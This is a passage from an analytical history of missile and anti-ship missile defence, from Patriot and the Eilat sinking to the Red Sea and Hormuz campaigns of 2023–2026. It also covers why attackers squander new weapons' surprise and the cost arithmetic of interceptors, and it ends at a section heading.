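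Part of the dispute was about what counted as an interception. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds so crudely that many broke up on the way down, and a Patriot might hit the fuel tank while the warhead kept falling. People who defended Patriot's record objected that news video had too few frames per second to show how far a Patriot had missed by. The two missiles approached each other at around two miles a second, so at 30 frames a second they would have moved about 350 feet closer between frames. That is a fair objection to measuring individual misses, but it does not explain the warheads that people saw explode on the ground. The Army's crews also had not kept good enough records to support its figures. The evidence is too weak to say that defenders had found a counter to ballistic missiles in 1991.

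One Patriot failure had a known cause, a timing error in the system's computer. The computer measured time in tenths of a second, which it could store only approximately, and the error grew while the system ran. After 100 hours the error was a third of a second, in which a Scud travels over 500 metres. On 25 February the radar of a battery at Dhahran searched the wrong place, so the battery never fired at a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Israeli users had reported the problem two weeks earlier, and programmers had already written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

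By 2003 the Army had a new Patriot interceptor, PAC-3, that destroyed a missile by hitting it directly. It used its own radar and small rocket motors in its nose to make the final course corrections. At a closing speed of 3 kilometres a second, each kilogram of interceptor has 4.5 million joules of kinetic energy (½*v*²), slightly more than a kilogram of TNT releases. A direct hit is therefore much more likely to destroy the warhead than a spray of fragments.

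During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army credited Patriot with stopping all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. Improved versions of the older, exploding interceptor made most of these interceptions, so the result is only limited evidence of how well direct hits work. The Iraqi missiles were also slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, and Iraq fired far fewer of them than Iran fired in the wars of 2025 and 2026.

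Defenders probably had no effective counter to even small attacks by short-range missiles until 2003 at the earliest, more than 58 years after the V-2 strike on Chiswick. In the Iraq war that year, Patriot batteries also shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries did not intercept Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles, which worked more like the V-1.

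## Anti-ship missiles and the defence of ships since 1967

An anti-ship cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft, like the V-1, but it carries a radar or other sensor that steers it into a ship. Such a missile first sank a warship in October 1967. Six years later the Israeli navy had a counter that worked in battle, but other navies kept losing ships to missiles for decades, often because crews did not use the defences they had.

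### The sinking of the Eilat

On 21 October 1967, two Egyptian boats fired four Soviet-made Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer Eilat, which was patrolling off Port Said. Three hit the ship. Of its 250 crew, 47 died and 91 were wounded (Schulte, 1994, *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*).

The attack surprised the crew, who did not fire the ship's guns. Kojukharov (2005), a Bulgarian naval officer, writes that the captain feared only submarines and ignored the two boats. Schulte writes that Israeli intelligence knew of the missiles at Port Said but failed to tell the captain.

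In 1943 German aircraft had already sunk several ships, including the Italian battleship Roma, with radio-guided bombs. An airman steered each bomb by radio, and by 1944 the Allies were jamming the link with some success. The Styx found its target with its own radar, so jamming a radio link would have had no effect on it.

Navies also knew about the Soviet missile boats. The Jerusalem Post's *Navy* recounts that Israel learned in the 1960s, after it had begun developing its own missile boats, that the Soviet boats existed and that Arab states would receive them. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing, the British and US navies had been thinking about the threat for about a decade, and it looked manageable. But most warships got jammers and decoys only after the Eilat sank, probably because no navy had lost a ship to such a missile before.

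### How much warning a ship gets

A missile that skims the waves stays below a ship's horizon for most of its flight. If the ship's radar is at height *h*₁ and the missile at height *h*₂, both in metres, the radar can detect the missile at a distance of up to about

*d* ≈ 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres

Each square root gives the distance from that height to the horizon. The constant is 4.12, rather than the 3.57 that geometry alone would give, because the air bends radar waves slightly downwards and they reach a little farther round the earth. For a radar 25 metres up and a missile at 3 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (5 + 1.73), or about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in about 90 seconds.

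Doubling the radar's height from 25 to 50 metres with a taller mast adds less than 9 kilometres of detection range, or 28 seconds of warning, and raising the heavy aerial makes the ship less stable. Ships had more warning of the Styx because it flew at about 100 metres, where a radar at 25 metres could detect it about 60 kilometres away. Later missiles, such as the French Exocet, flew much lower.

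A short-range gun has only a few seconds to destroy an incoming missile. The American Phalanx gun of the 1980s fired 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that mile in 5.4 seconds. If wreckage from a missile destroyed closer than 400 metres would still hit the ship, the gun has about four seconds, enough to fire about 200 rounds. Against a missile travelling at twice the speed of sound, it has less than two seconds.

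### Chaff at Latakia

The Israeli navy assigned Herut Tsemach, an electronics officer, to counter the Styx, but he had no captured missile to examine. The navy was also short of money. CIMSEC's *Orit* explains that most of the defence budget went to the air force and the army after the war of June 1967.

Israel responded by combining jammers with chaff, the modern form of the Window strips that British bombers had dropped over Hamburg. A ship fires rockets that scatter the strips nearby, and the missile may steer towards them while the ship moves away.

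Navies without such defences were still exposed. In December 1971 Indian boats fired seven Styx missiles at Karachi, and six hit targets. They sank a Pakistani destroyer and a minesweeper and badly damaged a second destroyer. Both destroyers had guns, but their crews were too surprised to use them, as the Eilat's crew had been.

On 6 October 1973, off the Syrian port of Latakia, Israeli and Syrian boats fought the first battle between missile boats. Syria's Styx missile had a range of about 25 nautical miles and Israel's Gabriel only about 12. An Israeli boat therefore had to cross some 13 miles under fire before it could shoot back, which would take 20 minutes at 40 knots. The Syrians fired eight missiles in the main exchange, and Schulte credits chaff with deceiving them all. The Israelis sank or drove aground five Syrian vessels.

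During the whole war, none of the 47 Styx missiles that Schulte counted hit an Israeli vessel, while 19 of 50 Gabriels hit enemy warships. Isegoria's *To this day, most warships have little staying power* (2026) gives a total of 101 missiles and also reports no harm to the Israelis.

Chaff and jamming may not fully explain why 47 Styx missiles missed in a row. Soviet designers had built the Styx to attack much larger ships. When the Egyptians tested it on a small Israeli fishing boat, the Orit, in 1970, all four missiles missed, although one came close enough to sink the boat. Israeli gunners also appeared to shoot down three missiles in 1973, but many of the officers involved thought that electronic measures had already diverted them or would have done so. Naval Gazing attributes the misses to both electronic warfare and the limitations of the Styx, which seems right, since there were too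 many for bad luck to explain.

A decoy can also endanger other ships. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, the British frigate Ambuscade used chaff to draw off two Argentine Exocets. The missiles flew on, hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a converted merchant ship carrying helicopters, and killed twelve people.

### Missiles and automatic guns

Navies also fitted short-range "point-defence" missiles, such as the American Sea Sparrow and the British Sea Wolf, to shoot down missiles that decoys failed to divert, an approach known as "hard kill". With most of the early systems, the ship had to keep a radar pointed at the target throughout the interception, so the number of these radars, or fire-control channels, limited how many missiles the ship could engage at once. Ousborne (1993) warned that many frigates, destroyers and amphibious ships had few channels, while attackers were getting better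 at making their missiles arrive together.

If a crew takes 30 of its 90 seconds to react, and each interception occupies a channel for 20 seconds, a ship with one channel can engage three missiles. It has only guns and decoys to use against a fourth that arrives with them.

The first confirmed case of a ship shooting down an anti-ship missile with its own missile came more than 23 years after the Eilat sank. On 25 February 1991 the British destroyer Gloucester used Sea Dart, a longer-range system, to shoot down a Silkworm missile that Iraqi forces had fired from Kuwait at the American battleship Missouri. Schulte cites a study of the incident showing that the Silkworm might easily have hit.

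Phalanx, which entered service around 1980, tracks its own shots and corrects its aim. The predictor that aimed British guns at V-1s did not do this, so if wind or a worn barrel threw the shells off, they kept missing in the same way.

Phalanx has a radar on the gun mounting that tracks both the incoming missile and the outgoing bullets. Its computer measures the angle between them, turns the gun to reduce it, and repeats the process while the gun fires, which engineers call closing the loop. If the bullets pass 3 metres to the left of a missile 1,000 metres away, the gun is off by 3 thousandths of a radian and turns that far to the right. A bullet takes about a second to travel a kilometre, so at that range the radar detects the result of each correction about a second late, and a four-second engagement allows only a few corrections.

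Automatic weapons and defensive missiles can also hit the wrong target. In 1992 the American carrier Saratoga accidentally fired two Sea Sparrows at a Turkish destroyer during an exercise. One hit the bridge and killed five people, including the captain. Crews therefore had good reasons to keep these weapons under manual control, but the delay could use up the few seconds in which the weapons were useful.

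### Four ships that failed to stop missiles

An Exocet hit the British destroyer Sheffield off the Falklands on 4 May 1982, killing 20 of the crew and starting fires that led to the loss of the ship. UK Defence Journal reports that the Board of Inquiry thought quick and correct reactions might have foiled the attack. But neither the captain, a submariner, nor his deputy, a helicopter pilot, was in the operations room, and the officer responsible for air defence had gone for a coffee.

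Sheffield's transmission to another vessel had blanked out the radar that could have detected the Argentine aircraft, according to a Guardian report quoted by Last Stand on Zombie Island. Another British destroyer, Glasgow, did detect them. Sheffield's crew fired no chaff, and Sandboxx reports that when the ship's air-defence officer hurried back, he did not believe the ship was within range of an Exocet.

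On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi pilot fired two Exocets at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, having mistaken it for an Iranian ship. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's timeline, an officer noticed at 9.07 p.m. that the aircraft had changed course. The crew first radioed the pilot at 9.08, as he was firing the second missile. They armed the chaff launchers and put the Phalanx gun on standby only after that call. At 9.09 a lookout reported a missile, but the report did not reach the officer directing the defence.

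The captain, Glenn Brindel, said he normally kept Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might fire at harmless low-flying aircraft, the Los Angeles Times reported in *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. According to the paper's *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, the crew also failed to turn the ship so that the gun could fire at the missiles.

The Navy's investigators concluded that Stark's weapons could have defended it if the crew had used them properly. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, Brindel accepted that the watch had shortcomings but said the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised". Even if he was right, a radar fault would not explain why the chaff and gun were not ready while an armed aircraft approached.

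The Israeli navy, which had defeated the Styx in 1973, made a similar mistake in July 2006. The Lebanese group Hezbollah hit the corvette Hanit with a missile fired from the shore and killed four of its crew. Hanit had modern defences, but its crew had left the automatic ones switched off because they did not expect a missile. The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) blames poor intelligence and reduced vigilance, and compares the attack with one in 1982, when Argentine forces fired an Exocet from a trailer on land and killed 13 people on the British destroyer Glamorgan. The British had not known that Argentina could launch Exocets from the shore.

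It is less clear why the Russian cruiser Moskva sank in the Black Sea in April 2022. Ukraine said it had hit the ship with two Neptune missiles, and American officials agreed. Russia at the time blamed a fire on board. Moskva carried long-range missiles, point-defence missiles and automatic guns. Analysts have suggested that its radars were faulty or its crew inattentive, but there has been no public inquiry like those into Sheffield and Stark, so neither explanation is certain.

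### Schulte's hit rates

Schulte, then a US Navy lieutenant, collected the known anti-ship missile attacks from 1967 to 1992 and divided the targets into three groups. Defenceless ships had no means of stopping a missile. Defendable ships had the means but did not use them, and defended ships did use them. He counted the near miss on the Orit as half a hit.

| Target | Missiles fired | Hits | Hit rate | Hit rate from 1982 |
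|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenceless | 63 | 57.5 | 91% | 98% |
| Defendable | 38 | 26 | 68% | 63% |
| Defended | 121 | 32 | 26% | 45% |

The large difference in hit rates between defendable and defended ships suggests that an alert crew made a ship much harder to hit. But 97 of the 121 shots at defended ships came from the 1973 war, in which the Styx never hit and the Gabriel hit 38 per cent of the time, so the average of 26 per cent describes neither missile well. Schulte also had to guess how some crews behaved, assuming, for instance, that Libyan boats had tried to defend themselves against American missiles in 1986.

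Schulte thought the figures since 1982 showed a trend in favour of the missile, but this is doubtful because five of the nine hits on defended ships in that period came from American missiles fired at a single Iranian patrol boat. Without them, the hit rate is 4 in 15, or 27 per cent, almost the same as for the whole period. He also counted the two Exocets of 25 May 1982 twice, once as misses against Ambuscade and once as hits on the Atlantic Conveyor.

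On average, 1.2 hits put a ship out of action, so even a fairly good defence might not save it. If each missile has a 26 per cent chance of hitting, a salvo of four has a 71 per cent chance of scoring at least one hit. London, by contrast, could survive a much larger share of V-1s getting through. Most of the ships hit were small, however, and Schulte warned that his estimates of how many hits a ship could survive were unreliable for ships above 7,000 tons.

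### The Red Sea from 2023

In October 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Nobody had used ballistic missiles against ships in war before, but some American destroyers already carried interceptors that could stop them. By January 2025, American ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles, according to TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*. The ships had fired 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 interceptors, 20 missiles of two other types and 160 shells from their five-inch guns.

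Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the surface fleet, said the ships were using about two rounds for each incoming missile. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) gives a figure of 380 separate engagements, but that is exactly the total number of missiles and shells fired, so it may be a count of rounds.

No Houthi missile is known to have hit an American warship, but in January 2024 the destroyer Gravely used Phalanx to shoot down one that had come within a nautical mile (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). At 300 metres a second, it was about six seconds away. The defenders' worst known mistake came in December 2024, when the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter.

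The Center for Maritime Strategy cautions that most of the Houthi missiles were old designs or home-built, and that the Houthis had not fired large salvos. A Danish frigate also had to leave the operation because its combat systems did not work together. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that a well-equipped, alert ship can stop a few missiles at a time, but it does not show how the same ship would do against dozens arriving together.

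The Navy learned faster as the fighting went on. McLane said that analysing the data from the first engagement took about 40 days, but that by early 2025 such analysis took about 48 hours. Specialists could then correct a ship's software or change its crew's training, and ships heading to the Red Sea received the latest lessons before they arrived.

*The Hidden Cost of a Missile* (Schuh, 2025) prices an SM-2 at about $2.2 million and an SM-6 at $4.3 million. At those prices, the 200 interceptors of these two types cost about $608 million, an average of $3 million each, so firing two at one incoming missile would cost about $6 million. By Schuh's count, the whole campaign used nearly $1 billion of munitions.

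News reports often compared these prices with those of the drones. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* gives a common example in which the drone costs $2,000. CSIS and Schuh both consider the comparison misleading, and Schuh points out that the interceptor may save a $2.5 billion destroyer and its crew. Crews also used guns and jamming against many of the simpler drones. Still, Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* reports that the Navy used more of these missiles in those 15 months than in the previous 30 years.

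### The war with Iran and merchant shipping

American warships faced a stronger opponent, Iran, in 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz on 4 March. *Damn the Cruise Missiles and Full Speed Ahead in Hormuz* (Wills, 2026) describes American destroyers passing through the strait under attack from cruise missiles, drones and small boats, with several near misses. The destroyer Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026).

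In September Iran said its ballistic missiles had damaged an American carrier and a destroyer. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran claims missile strikes on US carrier, destroyer* (2026) reports that Washington confirmed the attack but denied any damage. Both sides had reasons to misreport the damage, though serious damage to a carrier would be hard to hide for long.

The table gives the time until each kind of defence first worked or entered service. The first row starts with the radio-guided bombs, which the Allies countered during the war.

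| Clock starts at | Until decoys worked at Latakia, 1973 | Until Phalanx entered service, about 1980 | Until the first confirmed shoot-down by a ship's missile, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-guided bombs, 1943 | 30 years | 37 years | over 47 years |
| Sinking of the Eilat, October 1967 | 6 years | about 13 years | over 23 years |

The best-equipped warships can probably now defeat small attacks, but merchant ships still have almost no defences of their own. The Center for Maritime Strategy estimates that, until the spring of 2024, the Houthis hit only about 2 to 5 per cent of the merchant ships they attacked, though warships were protecting many of them. Most shipping companies still considered the risk too high. Container traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about 75 per cent in 2024 and had not recovered by mid-2025.

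In the essay *The Price of Doubt*, Jackson, a US Marine officer, finds the same pattern at Hormuz. Three months into the war, the US Navy had stopped nearly every attack on its ships, but commercial traffic was below a tenth of its earlier level. Jackson argues that insurers set their prices by the chance that one missile will get through, and that destroying more launchers will not reassure them while the war continues. Wills counts the destroyers' passage as proof that Iran had failed to control the strait. He is right that Iran could not keep warships out, but control of the strait also depends on whether tankers can use it, and before the war they carried about a fifth of the world's oil through it.

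## Why attackers often waste the surprise of a new weapon

Attackers have often started with too few new weapons, or too few troops to follow up, to gain much before the defender had a counter. At Ypres in 1915 the Germans had no reserves ready to follow the chlorine, and in June 1944 they opened the V-1 campaign with ten bombs instead of about 500. Partly for this reason, the vulnerability window has seldom decided a war. Britain's first tanks and Germany's magnetic mines help to explain why attackers start with too little, because some officers argued at the time for waiting in both cases.

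### Tanks, 1916–17

The tank was an armoured vehicle on tracks that could flatten barbed wire, cross trenches and keep out ordinary bullets. The British government ordered the first hundred in February 1916. That month Ernest Swinton, an army officer who had helped to start the project, wrote a paper on how to use them. He wanted the army to keep tanks secret until it could send them all forward in one great attack, and he warned against using them in small batches as they left the factory.

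Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, first used tanks on 15 September 1916, two and a half months into the battle of the Somme. Of his 49 tanks, 32 reached their starting points. Nine of these broke down, five got stuck, nine went ahead of the infantry, and nine lagged behind but helped to clear captured ground. The attackers took the village of Flers and advanced more than a mile in places, but they did not break through.

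The massed attack that Swinton had wanted came fourteen months later, at Cambrai on 20 November 1917. The British used 476 tanks, including 378 fighting tanks, and advanced up to five miles in a day. By that evening 179 tanks were out of action. The British had few fresh troops to follow up the advance, and a German counter-attack ten days later took back much of the ground.

The long warning helped the Germans less than Swinton had feared. They issued armour-piercing bullets that could go through the early tanks, but the British fitted thicker armour to the model they used at Cambrai. The Germans dug wider trenches, and the British dropped bundles of brushwood into them so that tanks could cross. Near the village of Flesquières, one German division had trained its field gunners to hit tanks, and they destroyed many on the first day. But most German commanders had seen tanks break down or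 sink into mud, and did not consider them a serious threat.

By Cambrai, the British had learned more about using tanks. In September 1916 their artillery left gaps in its barrage for the tanks to drive through. Where the tanks failed to arrive, the infantry walked towards machine guns that had not been shelled. For Cambrai the planners chose firm ground with few shell holes and trained the infantry to work with tanks. British gunners could also by then fire accurately without ranging shots, which would have warned the Germans. They could not do this well in 1916, so saving the tanks for a few more weeks would not have made an attack like Cambrai possible that autumn.

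### Magnetic mines, 1939–40

An ordinary contact mine floats on a mooring and explodes when a ship hits it. The German magnetic mine lay on the seabed and exploded when it detected a ship's magnetic field, which a steel hull picks up from the earth during construction. British minesweepers could not clear the new mines because they had equipment only for moored contact mines.

According to *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*, a chapter of Roskill's official history, Germany had only about 1,500 magnetic mines when war broke out and laid 470 in the first three months. They did damage disproportionate to their number. In mid-November only one of the three deep-water channels into the Thames was open. By the end of the year, mines of all kinds had sunk 79 merchant ships.

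Ships and submarines laid the first magnetic mines. According to Weapons and Warfare, the naval staff at first wanted to hold back the mines dropped from aircraft until it had enough for a concerted offensive, but changed its mind after reviewing production. The German air force still preferred to build up a stockpile. On 20 November nine seaplanes set out on the first mission, and five turned back because they had trouble navigating.

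Two nights later, a seaplane under machine-gun fire dropped its mine near Shoeburyness, at the mouth of the Thames. Sentries who saw it fall thought at first it was a parachutist and waded out until the tide forced them back, according to *Fighting the Secret Weapons*. On 23 November Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry, a naval mine specialist, took the mine apart on the mudflats.

The British had suspected magnetic mines since the first week of the war, but they needed to know what magnetic change would set one off. The recovered mine responded to a change in the vertical part of the field, whereas Britain's own magnetic mine responded to the rate of change in the horizontal part. Engineers could then design the "double L" sweep, in which two ships each towed a long electric cable. Current through the cables and the sea created a magnetic field that exploded the mines at a safe distance.

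The navy also began "degaussing" ships by fitting a cable around the hull and passing a current through it to cancel most of the ship's magnetism. A quicker treatment, called wiping, reduced the magnetism without a permanent cable. Neither made a ship immune, but crews became more willing to sail through mined waters. The effort was comparable to arming the whole merchant fleet.

By March 1940 the British press was announcing a successful countermeasure. Between 2 April and 10 May, German aircraft laid 188 mines off south-eastern England and the French Channel ports. These mines sank seven ships, or one for every 27 laid.

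The magnetic mine was less of a secret than Germany thought. Britain had laid magnetic mines in 1918, without much success, and had tested a magnetic sweep in July 1939. But the Admiralty had cut a ship for exploding magnetic mines from its 1939 budget as "unwarranted expenditure". Such ships did badly when the navy later used them, so the cut probably made little difference.

### Why they did not wait

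Slow production explains why the first attacks were small, but not why the attackers did not wait for more weapons. According to Weapons and Warfare, Germany had 554 air-dropped mines in stock in mid-March 1940 and expected to have about 1,250 by the end of April. Aircraft had dropped 68 in their first five missions.

Both commands thought the moment was urgent. In August 1916 Haig wrote that he could not wait any longer for more tanks, and that it would be folly not to use everything he had in what was likely to be the year's crowning effort. The *War Diary of the German Naval Staff* (US Office of Naval Intelligence, 1948, translated from the German) records that on 21 November 1939 Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, wanted to use every available ship, submarine and aircraft to exploit the confusion off the Thames.

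Urgency best explains when Haig and Raeder used their new weapons, but commanders can nearly always find a reason why this month matters more than the next. Haig's army had already suffered enormous losses on the Somme, and he had more reason than most to think that a few tanks might turn a disappointing battle into a victory. Raeder had less reason to hurry, because in November 1939 Germany was not about to invade Britain and no single month's sinkings could have starved the country.

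Doubt about an untried weapon does not explain the cases of the tank and the magnetic mine well. Falkenhayn had doubted gas, but Haig asked for about a thousand more tanks within days of Flers, and Raeder called the effect of the mines extraordinarily important. Earlier doubts could have led officials to build too few. Germany began the war with more than 20,000 contact mines, over thirteen times its stock of magnetic ones, but that could also be because the magnetic mine was newer.

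An army may need to try a weapon in battle to learn how to use it. The naval strategist James Holmes points out in *Article Review 145* (2020) that a weapon kept completely secret is likely to do badly if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. The tanks are good evidence for this, because a training ground would hardly have shown what gaps in a barrage could do to the infantry. The aerial mines are weaker evidence, because Germany lost several minelaying aircraft on the night of 5 December mostly to ice, bad weather and overloading, and crews could have learned about all of these over the Baltic.

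Attackers' fear of harming their own side mattered more with gas than with tanks or mines, where it played little part. Gas could blow back, as some of Britain's chlorine did at Loos in September 1915. The British also withheld Window, the foil strips dropped to confuse enemy radar, for more than a year, partly because it would confuse their own.

The last explanation is that attackers use a weapon early because a rival might be about to develop it too. France was already building tanks in 1916, and French officials asked the British to wait until both armies had them, but France was an ally, and Germany started its first tank programme only after Flers. Britain did have a magnetic mine in 1939, so waiting would have been riskier for Germany than its navy probably realised.

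### A rule for saving surprise

In *The rational timing of surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod observes that using a new weapon, a cracked code or a double agent usually risks revealing it. He asks when to take that risk and when to save the surprise for a more important event. In general, the attacker should save it until the stakes are high.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a simple model of when to attack a computer system. Such attacks often rely on a software flaw that the defender has not found, but the same reasoning applies to other weapons. Each year the attacker sees how much is at stake, *s*, but does not know what the stakes will be later. The weapon's stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. Its persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker waits.

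*V* is the value of having a working weapon, including all its expected future uses. A discount factor, *w*, makes next year's gains count for less than this year's. An attacker who uses the weapon now gets *s* and keeps it with probability *S*, so the total value is *s* + *wSV*. Waiting is worth *wPV*. Using the weapon is therefore better when

*s* + *wSV* > *wPV*, or *s* > *wV*(*P* − *S*)

The right-hand side is the attacker's average loss from exposing the weapon. If using the weapon doesn't make exposure more likely, *P* equals *S* and the attacker should use it at once.

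*V* depends in turn on how choosy the attacker is. Suppose the attacker uses the weapon whenever the stakes reach some threshold. If this happens with probability *q* in any year, and the average stakes are then *G*, the value is

*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*, so *V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

Suppose a die decides the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, with *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.4. If the attacker acts on a 3 or higher, *q* is 4/6 and *G* is 4.5. The numerator is 3 and the denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so *V* is about 5.77. The cut-off is 0.9 × 5.77 × 0.4, or about 2.1, so the attacker should wait on a 1 or 2 and act on a 3 or higher, as assumed.

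The table gives *V* for each threshold. The last column repeats the calculation with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, because a few international crises matter far more than the rest.

| Attacker acts on a roll of | Value with stakes of 1 to 6 | Value with stakes of 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 5.47 | 16.4 |
| 2 or more | 5.75 | 17.8 |
| 3 or more | 5.77 | 19.2 |
| 4 or more | 5.43 | 20.3 |
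| 5 or more | 4.58 | 20.0 |
| 6 only | 2.94 | 15.7 |

With evenly spread stakes, an attacker who always acts at once loses only 5 per cent of the best possible value, while one who waits for a 6 loses about half. With the uneven stakes, the attacker loses about a fifth by acting at once and nearly a quarter by waiting for the biggest crisis.

In 2010, China stopped exporting rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importers then began investing in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too early. It had supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports and could probably have kept that power for years by not using it. But its power survived better than they expected. When China restricted exports again in 2025, some foreign car factories had to stop work. This shows how hard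 *S* is to estimate, even afterwards. Paulson and Griffin propose a different model in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, partly because it has fewer quantities that are hard to measure.

The model also leaves out two things that mattered for tanks and mines. Attackers had a reason to wait, because factories were making more of both and each would have been worth more the next year. But attackers also learned by using the weapons, so an early trial could be worthwhile. If a trial raises the weapon's later value from *V* to *V*′, it is worth making even when nothing is at stake, provided that *SV*′ > *PV*. With the numbers above, the trial would have to more than double the weapon's value. The lessons of 1916 may well have done that for the tank. Its stealth also proved fairly high, since the Germans still had no reliable counter fourteen months later.

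### Concealing and revealing in peacetime

A state can also give up a secret deliberately, to deter an enemy or impress allies. The political scientists Green and Long (2019) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if others could duplicate it and the adversary might be slow to respond. The state should hide a capability that is unique and easy to counter.

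The earlier essay *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) gives examples from the Cold War. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making the submarines quieter. When a spy ring revealed the tracking, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of what they had lost. In 1983, by contrast, the United States published intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The interception method was not unique, and the Soviets would have found it slow and expensive to change their air defence communications.

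A state may be able to reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that it had stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, while apparently feeding it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Hiding how the aircraft worked may have helped, but stealth was difficult to counter even for someone who understood it.

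By this reasoning, the magnetic mine was worth keeping secret, because Britain had strong reason to respond quickly and could counter the mine fairly cheaply once it knew how it worked. The tank was much harder to counter, even after defenders had seen one.

### How much of the early use was a mistake

Haig's decision to use tanks in 1916 was mostly reasonable. He gave up some surprise, and the British probably lost more tanks to the gunners at Flesquières as a result. But the army needed experience with tanks, and a larger attack in 1917 would still have needed fresh troops to follow it. Even the surprise at Cambrai did not produce a lasting breakthrough.

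The aerial mining of November 1939 looks more like an error. Ships and submarines had laid magnetic mines for weeks without the British recovering an intact one, but the British got one two days after aircraft began laying them. A mine dropped by parachute over a tidal estuary can easily land where someone can walk out to it, so using aircraft made the mines harder to keep secret. The aircraft dropped too few mines to make up for this.

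Raeder had also misjudged how long the secret would last. In his *Report of the Commander in Chief, Navy, to the Führer* of 8 December 1939, he told Hitler to expect the British to discover and copy the mine's firing device "within one or two years". Ouvry had taken one of the mines apart fifteen days earlier. If Raeder's estimate had been right, using the mines early would have made sense even for modest gains.

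In January 1940 the German naval staff wrote that it, too, could not yet judge whether it had been right to drop the mines so soon, as quoted by Weapons and Warfare. It decided to keep mining Britain's east coast but leave the west coast alone until it had enough mines and aircraft for a large offensive. This could save only part of the surprise, because a sweeping method that worked in the Thames would also work off Liverpool.

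Holding back might not have gained Germany much time, however. The British had exploded a magnetic mine with an improvised sweep on 20 October, a month before the first air drop, and could have recovered one laid by a ship. By waiting, the Germans would have given up some early sinkings for a larger attack against a defender who was already working on countermeasures.

Early use in small numbers can also succeed. The United States dropped its first two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, almost as soon as they were ready. Japan surrendered within a week of the second, though the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it. A history of weapons that defenders later countered leaves out cases like this, so it probably exaggerates how often attackers wasted their surprise.

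## Whether a working defence is affordable

A defence that hits its targets can still fail if the attacker can add weapons more cheaply than the defender can stop them. The popes abandoned their ring of bastions around Rome because of high costs, and the US Navy worried about costs in the Red Sea. But comparing the prices of the two sides' weapons can mislead, because it leaves out what the attacker's weapons would have destroyed and how many interceptors the defender has left.

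### Leakage and the cost-exchange ratio

At a cost-exchange ratio of 4, the defender has to spend $4 million to offset every extra $1 million the attacker spends on weapons.

The defender's cost depends on how many shots each target needs. If an interceptor destroys its target with probability *p*, it misses with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* interceptors all miss, which is also the leakage, is

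(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an attacker fires 100 missiles that cost $2 million each. The defender's interceptors cost $4 million each and hit 70 per cent of the time.

| Interceptors per missile | Missiles that get through | Total cost of interceptors | Cost of each extra missile stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | $400 million | $5.7 million |
| 2 | 9 | $800 million | $19 million |
| 3 | 2.7 | $1,200 million | $63 million |

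If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, every missile the attacker adds costs $2 million and requires another $8 million of interceptors, so the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is 4. If the attacker doubles the salvo from 100 missiles to 200 and the defender still has 200 interceptors, the defender can fire only one at each missile, and sixty missiles get through instead of nine.

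A defender could save interceptors by firing a second one at a missile only if the first missed. In the example, this would take about 130 interceptors instead of 200 to stop the same number of missiles. But defenders often don't have time to see whether the first one hit. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a March 2026 report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), says the Gulf states have only 3 to 10 minutes to respond to an Iranian missile.

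The formula also assumes that interceptors miss independently of one another. A fault that affects them all, such as the timing error in the Patriot battery at Dhahran in 1991, can make extra shots useless.

A hit rate of 70 per cent is at least plausible. On 23 June 2025, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. *Burn Rate*, a JINSA study (Cicurel, 2025), reports that Patriot batteries used about 30 interceptors and stopped 13 of the missiles. The formula predicts that 1.3 would get through, given two shots at each missile and a 70 per cent hit rate. The interceptors cost $111 million, and the missiles between $2 million and $49 million, depending on their type.

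### Nitze's test

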